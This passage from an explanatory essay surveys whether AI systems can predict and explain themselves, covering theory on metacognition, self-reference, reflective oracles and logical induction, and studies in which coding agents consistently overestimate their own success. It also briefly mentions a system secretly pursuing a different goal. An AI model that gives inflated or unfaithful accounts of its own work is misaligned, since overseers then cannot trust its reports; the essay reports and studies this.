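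The experiment was about zippers and locks, not the participants' own minds, so it is only indirect evidence about self-explanation. It does show that people can be generally intelligent and still have poorly calibrated confidence in their explanations. But it also suggests that explaining is useful, because the participants found gaps in their knowledge by trying to explain, and someone who needed to repair a lock would benefit from finding those gaps first.

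### The argument from hard decisions

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for metacognition. Its authors are psychologists and computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell. The paper examines what makes some human decisions wise, focusing on problems that nobody can solve by calculation, for example because two values have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation keeps changing. People approach such problems with rules of thumb and stories about what might happen. In one example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. She could have followed "trust your own judgment" or "trust whoever knows most", two good rules that conflict.

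The argument can be put like this.

1. An agent in the open world keeps meeting problems that it can't solve by calculation.
2. The simple strategies that work on such problems need the right information, conflict with one another, and sometimes break down.
3. To look for information, choose between strategies and catch absurd results, an agent has to model its own computations and use the model to steer what it does next.
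4. So an agent that copes well with the open world needs metacognition.
5. People need metacognition to justify their decisions, so an agent that has it would probably be easier to explain too.

Johnson and colleagues present explainability as a likely benefit, not a condition of intelligence. The last step of their argument is also weaker than it looks, because they write that, on every theory, justifying a decision requires metacognition, but an agent with metacognition might still be unable to justify its decisions.

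They give two accounts of how explanation might follow from metacognition. On the first, people are conscious of the strategies that guide their behaviour, and explain themselves by reporting what they have observed. Daphne notices that she doesn't understand the symptoms, which makes her less confident, and she can say so. Explainability then comes "for free" with metacognition. On the second, which co-author Nick Chater defends in *The Mind Is Flat*, there are no hidden reasons to observe. Daphne sees what she has done and works backwards to a story that would make sense of it. The story may well be false, but once she has told it, it shapes what she does later.

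These accounts have very different consequences for faithfulness. If Daphne observes her reasons, a good enough monitor would make her explanations faithful. If she makes them up, an explanation could be false about the decision it describes but still predict later ones. Suppose she deferred to her colleague on Monday because she was tired, but says she did it because he knew the history. If she then makes a habit of deferring to whoever knows the history, her explanation will be true of Friday's decision, and her colleagues can use it to predict what she'll do, even though it was false about Monday's. The stocking experiment suggests that people make up at least some of their reasons.

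The version published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 makes a narrower claim. Johnson and colleagues now grant that language models have basic forms of metacognition. Models can monitor and control some of their own activations, and on easier mathematics problems they can judge whether a step went in the right direction. According to the article, they still lack "perspectival" metacognition, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and balancing the viewpoints of several people. This is a different skill from checking one's reasoning on a problem with a clear answer, so the revised argument does not imply that AI should struggle with mathematics.

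A household robot is a better case for explanation than Daphne. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) describes a robot that plans to hang the washing outside because the forecast is sunny. When the forecast changes to rain, the robot has to work out which of its decisions depended on sunshine, so that it can change only those. It needs a record of its own planning to do this. If the robot has recorded "laundry on Saturday, because of the sunny forecast" and uses this to revise the plan, then the record is a grounded explanation, and the robot would do its job worse without it.

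Nolte and colleagues reviewed 36 architectures that keep memories of their own thinking, and concluded that such memories could improve adaptability and explainability. But the field has no shared benchmarks, so it is hard to say how large the improvement is or whether another design could match it. The robot could also plan the whole week again from scratch, which would take more computation but would not need a record of reasons.

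Nor does the record have to be in words. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, reduce self-regulation to a chain:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; z \;\rightarrow\; a \;\rightarrow\; h_{t+1}$$

Here $u$ is some intermediate material, $z$ a signal that the system derives from it, $a$ an action and $h_{t+1}$ the system's later state. Suppose the heart-disease model produces five answers for one patient, three "no" and two "yes" ($u$). It treats the disagreement as a sign that it may be wrong ($z$), requests an exercise test ($a$), and stores a note to request one for similar patients ($h_{t+1}$). Ji and colleagues count this as metacognition because the signal changes what happens next, and they state that metacognition requires no conscious introspection. In this example, the model controls itself well without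 an explanation of why its answers disagreed.

The argument from hard decisions gives good reason to require calibrated and discriminating confidence. An agent that can't tell its good plans from its bad ones will waste effort and take needless risks, and current agents often overestimate their chances of success. The argument gives weaker support for requiring explanation. It covers cases like the laundry, where knowing the reason for a decision is the easiest way to know when to change it.

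### The argument from self-reference

The strongest claim comes from Hai Zhao, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *A Mathematical Theory of AGI* (2026). *BriLLM-MetaPred* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Zhao co-wrote, summarises the theory and builds a language model on it.

1. A generally intelligent system must be capable of unrestricted self-reflection. It must be able to reason about its own reasoning, then about that reasoning, and so on without limit, and the process must settle down.
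2. Only one kind of learning mechanism, which Zhao calls MetaPred, makes this possible.
3. So MetaPred is necessary for general intelligence. Zhao also argues that it is sufficient.

MetaPred uses a single changing set of numbers, its state, both to represent its input and to make predictions. The system compares where one step of its own dynamics would take this state with where several steps would, and training reduces the difference. Ideally, the state reaches a fixed point, where further steps leave it unchanged, so endless reflection would do no harm. If each step shrinks the distance between any two states to at most $L$ times its previous value, with $L$ below 1, a standard theorem guarantees that the process converges to one such point. With $L = 0.5$, ten steps shrink any distance to at most about a thousandth of its original size. Liu, Lin and colleagues note that a trained model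 is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

The premise that general intelligence needs unlimited self-reflection is most of what the argument was supposed to establish. People are generally intelligent but don't seem capable of unlimited self-reflection. Most lose track after a few levels of thinking about their own thinking.

The experiments don't support the theory much either. The researchers trained a small model with and without the fixed-point objective, which they describe as part of the theory's required core. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 36.70 with the objective and 36.68 without, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers suggest that the objective helps when the model can adjust itself while running. But when they turned on these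 adjustments in a partly trained model, its average prediction error only fell from 8.5122 to 8.5121. The complete system did have 11% to 18% lower perplexity than a conventional model of the same size, though the two may have used different amounts of computation. A small-scale comparison with one other design can't show that general intelligence requires the complete system's design.

MetaPred also measures itself by comparing numbers, which does not explain why it predicted one word rather than another. If Zhao were right, a generally intelligent system would have to be consistent with itself, but it might still be unable to explain itself. Whether a system can fully predict itself is a separate mathematical question.

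### Theorems from systems that can't reliably explain themselves

Computer-checked mathematics challenges all of these arguments. A language model can write a proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. If Lean accepts it, mathematicians can rely on the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof.

A proof explains why a theorem is true, but not why the model tried one approach and dropped others, or what in its computation led to the decisive idea. Because the proof fully justifies the answer, a model can prove theorems, and readers can accept its proofs, without the model faithfully explaining how it found them.

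The example counts only against the need to explain, not against self-monitoring. A system that finds a long proof has presumably recognised and abandoned many dead ends, which is error monitoring and correction in Burnell and colleagues' sense.

A defender of self-explanation could reply that proofs are unusually easy to check, while much other work is open-ended. A model can fail 999 out of 1,000 attempts at a proof and still succeed, because Lean rejects the failures. A doctor who manages a chronic illness over ten years has no such check. She gets one attempt per patient and may never learn whether another treatment would have been better. Success at proofs therefore doesn't show that a system could do such work without self-knowledge.

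This reply is right that, without an outside checker, an agent depends on its own sense of when it is likely to be wrong. But that sense is again calibrated confidence. An agent that could identify its ten worst treatment plans could discard them without being able to explain what was wrong with them.

Explanation becomes harder to avoid when open-ended work involves other people. Colleagues have to approve a plan, correct it, or take it over halfway, and they can't do this well without knowing what the plan depends on. The arguments from trust and capability overlap here, because part of the job is getting others to rely on the work for good reasons. But colleagues mostly need a justification of the plan that they can check themselves. They need a faithful account of how the system arrived at the plan mainly when they can't check it directly, or when they suspect that the system is pursuing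 a different goal.

### Decisions too complex to explain

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a superintelligent system could not explain all its decisions, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His example is a network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. Nobody would learn anything from an explanation that listed all hundred facts and all the network's weights. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be easier to understand, but it would omit 98 others that also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

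Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. He says an explanation has to be shorter than the whole model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, so explaining is like compressing a file without loss. Some files can't be compressed, because there are $2^N$ strings of $N$ zeros and ones but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings. For $N = 3$, there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. He concludes that some decisions similarly have no explanation shorter than the model itself.

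A system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. But then it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which Yampolskiy thinks could itself be dangerous. He adds that a system may not understand how it makes a particular decision, and compares it to split-brain patients, who have had surgery to cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In experiments, these patients readily invent reasons for their actions after the fact.

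The compression argument shows that some strings are incompressible, but not that the decisions of a trained network are among them. A network that has found a rule, such as the one that adds numbers by rotation, has a mechanism much shorter than its list of weights. The argument also depends on what counts as "relevant to the decision". Suppose the mortgage network adds up points and approves applicants whose total is above zero. A low income takes 60 points off one applicant's total, and the other 99 facts could never add more than 40. Then "the income was too low" completely explains why the network rejected him, even though the other facts changed the total. If they could add as many as 80 points, the same explanation would leave out something that mattered. Whether a short explanation is accurate therefore depends on the decision, and there is no general reason to expect that it must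 be inaccurate.

Yampolskiy's standard of 100% accuracy is also higher than the usual one, which allows explanations to be more or less faithful. A system could report, with 70% confidence, that income accounts for most of the decision. For a very capable system, estimating how much an explanation leaves out may be more realistic than leaving nothing out.

But if he is right about even some decisions, the claim that general intelligence requires complete self-explanation is doubtful. A superintelligent system would be better than people at nearly everything and would still make decisions it couldn't fully explain. Requiring a full explanation before letting it act would rule out some of its best decisions. That loss may be reasonable for the sake of safety, but the reason for the requirement would then be trust, as it was for Elton.

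## Can a system predict its own outputs, even in principle?

Predicting one's own outputs is the first of the four abilities in the claim about general AI agents. Some systems cannot do it perfectly, however much computing power they have, because the prediction changes the output. Probabilistic self-prediction is possible, and several theorems show how well it could work. Most of these theorems concern idealised systems with unlimited time or computing power, so they describe the best a real system could do.

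### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a program has to output 0 or 1. It first looks up a prediction of its own output and then outputs the other number, so every definite prediction is wrong. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the program would still do the opposite of whatever was predicted. Alan Turing used the same trick in 1936 to prove that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

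The problem arises only when the program reads the prediction. Someone who sees that the program has looked up a 1 can write down "0", keep it hidden from the program, and be right every time. An outsider can therefore predict this program's output even though the program can't, which is the reverse of privileged access.

Useful self-predictions often make themselves false in a similar way. Suppose a household robot predicts that it will drop a glass, so it tightens its grip and doesn't drop it. The prediction was false but useful. The robot needs a conditional prediction, such as "I will drop the glass if I don't tighten my grip", which can be true even if the robot then tightens its grip.

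Predicting a probability instead of a definite output does not help if the contrary program is deterministic. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that it outputs 1, and suppose it outputs 1 if $p$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Every prediction is then wrong, because the program always outputs 1 when $p = 0.3$, for example, and always outputs 0 when $p = 0.5$. But suppose the program randomises, and outputs 1 with probability $1 - p$. A prediction of 0.8 is still wrong, because the real probability is 0.2, but a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right.

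More generally, let $f(p)$ be the probability that the program outputs 1 after reading the prediction $p$. An accurate prediction is a fixed point, a value for which $f(p) = p$. If $f$ has no jumps, there is at least one fixed point. The graph of $f$ starts on or above the diagonal line $y = p$ and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. The program that doesn't randomise has no fixed point because its $f$ jumps from 1 to 0 at $p = 0.5$, crossing the line without meeting it.

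However, the accurate prediction may not be very useful. A program that correctly gives itself a 50% chance of outputting 1 is calibrated but can't predict which output it will produce, like a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning.

### The cost of simulating oneself

Even a system that doesn't react to predictions can't predict its own output by first running an exact copy of itself to the end. The copy would first have to run another copy, and so on, so none of them would ever reach an output. If a run took 1,000 steps and included a complete step-by-step simulation of itself, the simulation would take all 1,000 steps and leave none for using the result. A second computer of the same speed could run the copy, but its prediction would arrive no earlier than the system's output.

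Memory is also limited. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a self-model that included every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent. An agent can still contain a full copy of its own rules, because a standard programming trick lets a program contain its complete source code. The difficulty is storing and running every detail of its current state while also doing something else.

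Neither limit rules out shortcuts. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million steps, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. A heart-disease model takes a similar shortcut if it guesses its own answer from its known tendency to answer "yes" for older men. Such guesses are sometimes wrong, so the model also needs to estimate how reliable they are.

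### Knowing one's own probabilities

Self-reference also limits what a language can express about itself. In 1936, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could express "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly if it is false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a "loophole" in this theorem. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who worked on the problem there, found it by replacing truth with probability.

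Their system assigns a probability $P(\varphi)$ to every sentence $\varphi$, including sentences about $P$ itself. It obeys a reflection principle for all fractions $a$ and $b$:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$$

The system can be certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.62, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63. Suppose a sentence $G$ means "$P(G)$ is below 0.5". If $P(G)$ were 0.4, the system would be certain that $P(G)$ is below 0.5, which is what $G$ means, so $P(G)$ would have to be 1. If $P(G)$ were 0.6, the system would be certain that $G$ is false, so $P(G)$ would have to be 0. Only 0.5 is consistent. The system is then certain that $P(G)$ lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can't be certain whether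 $P(G)$ is below, above or exactly 0.5.

The theorem shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists. But the proof uses a more general fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute the probabilities.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the idea to the outputs of programs instead of sentences. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. Given a program $M$ and a number $p$, the paper's oracle must answer "yes" if the probability that $M$ outputs 1 is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The programs can also query the oracle, even about themselves.

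The contrary program now queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| How often the oracle answers "yes" | How often the program outputs 1 | Answer that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Always "no" |
| 70% | 30% | Always "no" |
| 50% | 50% | "Yes" or "no" at random |
| 20% | 80% | Always "yes" |

Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle has to answer at random, which makes the program behave at random too. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that follows the rule for every program that is sure to stop and output 0 or 1, including programs that query the oracle about one another.

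Predicting oneself and predicting others are closely connected, as the game of Matching Pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. If they use a reflective oracle instead, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

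No computer can run such an oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can approximate one better and better, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. All the players also have to consult the same oracle, and it is hard to see why agents built by different companies would.

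### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, came closer to something a computer could run. They wanted a principled way to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π is already settled, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7. The output of a known program is the same kind of fact, and so is the output of one's own program.

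Their method treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A system is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The researchers describe an algorithm that satisfies this condition and prove that every logical inductor has certain kinds of self-knowledge.

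A logical inductor learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately, even when it is very uncertain of the answer. For large $n$, it assigns a probability of about 10% to "the $n$th digit of π is a 7", assuming that there is no quick way to guess the digits. It also becomes nearly certain of the sentence "my probability today for this digit being a 7 is between 9% and 11%".

A logical inductor can also handle self-referential sentences. The researchers imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks you how likely this claim is: "at 10 am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". If you become confident that it is true, your probability is above 80%, which makes the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability is below 80%, which makes the claim true. A logical inductor gives a series of such claims probabilities that approach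 80%, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80% the next one will fall on.

It also learns to trust its later beliefs. If it currently prices a sentence at 60 cents and a trader could foresee a price of 80 cents next week, the trader would buy now and sell then. To avoid being exploited, the inductor has to raise its price today. Roughly, for any probability $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

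If the system learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of a sentence, it immediately becomes at least about 95% sure of it. The exact theorem uses a gradual cut-off at the threshold $p$ (here 95%), because with a sharp one it would fail for sentences like the one about the scanner.

However, these guarantees hold only in the limit, over infinite sequences of similar sentences, and don't cover a particular sentence on a particular day. An inductor could assign a false sentence a probability of 100% today and correct it in a thousand years. Nor can any program calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its probability will take to reach, say, 99%. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

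Still, logical induction comes closer than the other results to showing that self-knowledge is necessary. It requires only that nobody can exploit the reasoner's prices, and self-knowledge follows from that. A reasoner that sets prices on sentences about its own beliefs and keeps getting them wrong in a simple pattern will lose money to anyone who spots the pattern. The argument doesn't apply to a system that never assigns probabilities to sentences about itself, and it concerns only a system's knowledge of its confidence, not of its reasons.

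### Replacing planning with self-prediction

AIXI is a theoretical agent that many researchers use as a standard for ideal decision-making. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, favours the simpler ones, and plans by searching through all possible futures. No computer could run it. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced the search with self-prediction and called the result Self-AIXI. It chooses its next action by the rule

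$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $\xi$ the agent's beliefs about its environment, and $\zeta$ its prediction of its own behaviour, learned from its past actions. $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as predicted. A chess player could do the same by choosing the move that works best given how she usually plays, without calculating every line to the end. If the move is better than her usual ones, she has a slightly better record to predict from next time.

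Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. They assume that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers when predicting itself, and that its predictions are reasonable in situations it doesn't usually encounter. They only conjecture that the second assumption normally holds.

The second assumption matters. For example, a delivery robot can turn right for 6 points or left towards a second junction, where one turn earns 10 points and the other earns 0. It predicts that it would choose at random at the second junction, so it values going left at 5 points and always goes right. It would actually take the 10-point turn, but it never goes there to find this out, so it earns 4 points less than it could on every trip. The robot predicts its actual behaviour perfectly but is wrong about what it would do at the second junction.

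*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) objects that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and suggests making the agent occasionally take a random action. The robot would sometimes go left, see itself choose well at the second junction, and correct its prediction. With this change, the agent's performance eventually comes close to the best possible, even without those assumptions. Wyeth and colleagues addressed the first assumption by using reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour.

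In small experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others. Self-prediction therefore looks like a workable alternative to planning. But these theorems can't show that self-prediction is necessary, because they measure success by how closely Self-AIXI matches AIXI, which has no learned model of its own behaviour. AIXI predicts itself only in the limited sense that its plans assume it will keep choosing the best action.

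### Agents that are part of their world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because AIXI treats itself as outside its environment. Real agents are part of the world, and other agents try to predict them. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) therefore designed agents that use a single model to predict both their observations and their own actions.

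As a result, an agent's own action becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other copy does, so standard game theory recommends it. But if an agent believes that the other copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, it expects $3q$ points from cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning is controversial because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything, and according to causal decision theory only the effects of a choice should count.

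For its predictions to become accurate, the agent must start by giving the true universe a probability above zero, which researchers call having a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange when several agents model each other. The first agent's list of possibilities has to include the second agent's strategy, but that strategy depends on the second agent's own list, which has to include the first agent's strategy. Adding a strategy to one list can change the best strategy for the other agent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor meets the grain-of-truth requirement even in this case. Agents that use it learn to predict themselves and each other, and eventually each acts almost optimally given its own beliefs.

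These agents can cooperate where classical agents of the same kind would not, but self-prediction is not the only way to achieve cooperation. Earlier researchers, whom Meulemans and colleagues cite, achieved it by letting agents read each other's source code. Wyeth and colleagues also showed that agents can learn to predict each other consistently while treating themselves as separate from their environment. A self-model may still be an agent's most natural way to deal with copies of itself.

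### Predicting an output is not explaining it

None of these systems has to explain anything. A logical inductor can identify the 10% probability it gives a sentence without being able to explain how it arrived at that number. Self-AIXI predicts its next action from its past ones, but neither its predictions nor its choices include an explanation of its actions.

A system that could simulate itself perfectly might still be unable to explain its outputs. Suppose the heart-disease model could run an exact copy of itself on any patient file. It would correctly predict that its answer changes to "yes" if the man is twenty years older. If a file contained ten yes-or-no facts, 1,024 runs would cover every possible patient, and anyone could use the table of results to check which facts mattered for this man. With 30 facts, there would be more than a billion possible patients, so the model would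 need a way to choose which changes to try. Even a complete table would not show how the network arrives at its answers, since two networks can produce the same table in different ways.

An explanation can also be faithful without allowing precise predictions. "I said no mainly because he is under 55" may correctly identify the main cause of one answer, but it isn't enough to predict the model's answer for a 50-year-old man with high cholesterol.

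## How well do AI agents predict their own success?

An agent needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed so that it can decide whether to start a task, carry on or ask for help. It rarely needs to predict its exact output, and the theorems about self-reference don't prevent it from estimating its chances well. But in experiments on coding and other computer work, agents built on language models have mostly predicted far higher success rates than they achieved.

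### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers can get a confidence from the heart-disease model in four ways:

- They ask for it, and the model writes "I am 80% sure".
- They read off the probability that the network assigns to its answer, such as 80% for the token "no".
- They run the model ten times and count how often the answers agree. Eight "no"s make 80%.
- They train a probe, a small added predictor that takes the network's activations as input and outputs the probability that the answer is right.

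Much of the later research starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' answer probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Calibration also depended on the question format. Without letters, a model splits its probability between different wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing an option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

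Open questions have no lettered options, so the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They called the probability the model assigned to "true" P(True). Larger models were better at judging their answers, and showing a model several of its other answers first also helped.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. An added output, called P(IK) for "I know", was trained to predict success from the question alone. After training on trivia only, P(IK) could still partly separate the mathematics and coding questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new subjects.

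In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) studied what trained confidence tracks. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is perfect). After training, estimates from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

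Often, however, the trained estimates followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88, but its chance of answering correctly is 0.01. On unfamiliar medical topics, one model's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, the estimates tracked accuracy better (0.99 against 0.84).

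This kind of confidence estimate flags possible errors when a model's answers vary, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time. Counting agreement across samples has the same weakness.

A successful probe doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself either. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and compared this with using the activations of a different model that had read the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Where one was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success slightly better on factual questions but no better on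 mathematical ones.

### Good decisions based on bad estimates

Unlike a model answering a question in one step, an agent may need dozens of steps and can waste a lot of money before it fails. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them try. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve, but the estimates were far from perfect at separating those tasks from the ones they couldn't.

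In a second experiment, the models were offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose tasks of which a model could solve half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

A model can reason correctly from its confidence estimates and still earn nothing if those estimates are too high. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on each of five contracts, of which it can solve four, and a 70% chance on each of five others, of which it can solve one. A contract with success probability $p$ is worth $2p - 1$ dollars on average, so to maximize its average earnings, the model should accept whenever $p$ is above 50%. It accepts all ten contracts, which would earn $6 by its estimates, but it earns $0. With calibrated estimates of 80% and 20%, it would accept only the first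 five and earn $3.

Claude Sonnet 3.5's profits rose with experience, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. But it had become no better at predicting which tasks it could solve, and its stated estimates had dropped only a little. In the example, this is like keeping the estimates of 90% and 70% but declining every task with an estimate below 80%, which also earns $3. GPT-4.1 was also shown its own failures but hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

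Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the inflated estimates caused the losses. Their main evidence is that, for each level of earnings so far, they could find a cut-off such that a model accepted nearly all contracts above it and declined nearly all below it. They then used the cut-offs to work out how much a model values its total earnings $w$:

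$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Here $p$ is the cut-off and $u$ is the value of the earnings. $u$ always rises with $w$, which they count as a further sign of rationality. But any cut-offs between 0 and 1 would give that result, because the equation makes each step in $u$ a positive multiple of the one before.

They also interpret the high cut-offs as aversion to risk, but a model that had learned to discount its own estimates would behave the same way. The models' instructions did describe accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

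### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents get better at estimating their chance of success as they work on a task. They used 499 software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every action. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the ones they went on to fail. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

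*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A fresh copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, made the estimates. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges the work of another copy of itself, not whether an agent remembers where it struggled. The table gives the average predictions, with the AUROC in brackets.

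| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted after seeing the repair | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Seeing the finished repair did not help any model tell good repairs from bad ones. All three separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt, although with 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix required the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking repair, which failed.

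Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was larger in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. A reviewer asked to decide whether a repair is correct tends to list its good features, while one asked to find faults traces the code further. For example, one repair was supposed to add an identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance that the repair was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly found that a later function would remove the identifier, and estimated 25%.

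However, the instruction might simply make a model more pessimistic overall, which improves calibration whenever most attempts fail. This happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so a simple correction to its original estimates would have worked at least as well. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Those two models seem to have found real faults when looking for bugs, but the difference between successes and failures wasn't statistically significant for either model.

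Agents can judge some finished work much better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, and asked them to state their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities and mostly better than agreement across eight separate runs. But halfway through, no measure they tested exceeded 0.60.

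Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to the agents' changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it combined the clues and found Francis Bartels. The early estimates applied to searches it later abandoned. On the benchmark this question came from, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run.

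The contrast with the software repairs may come from the difference in tasks. The agent can check whether a candidate for the headmaster fits all the clues in the question, but a reviewer who can't run the code has no comparable check.

### Rewarding confidence that comes true

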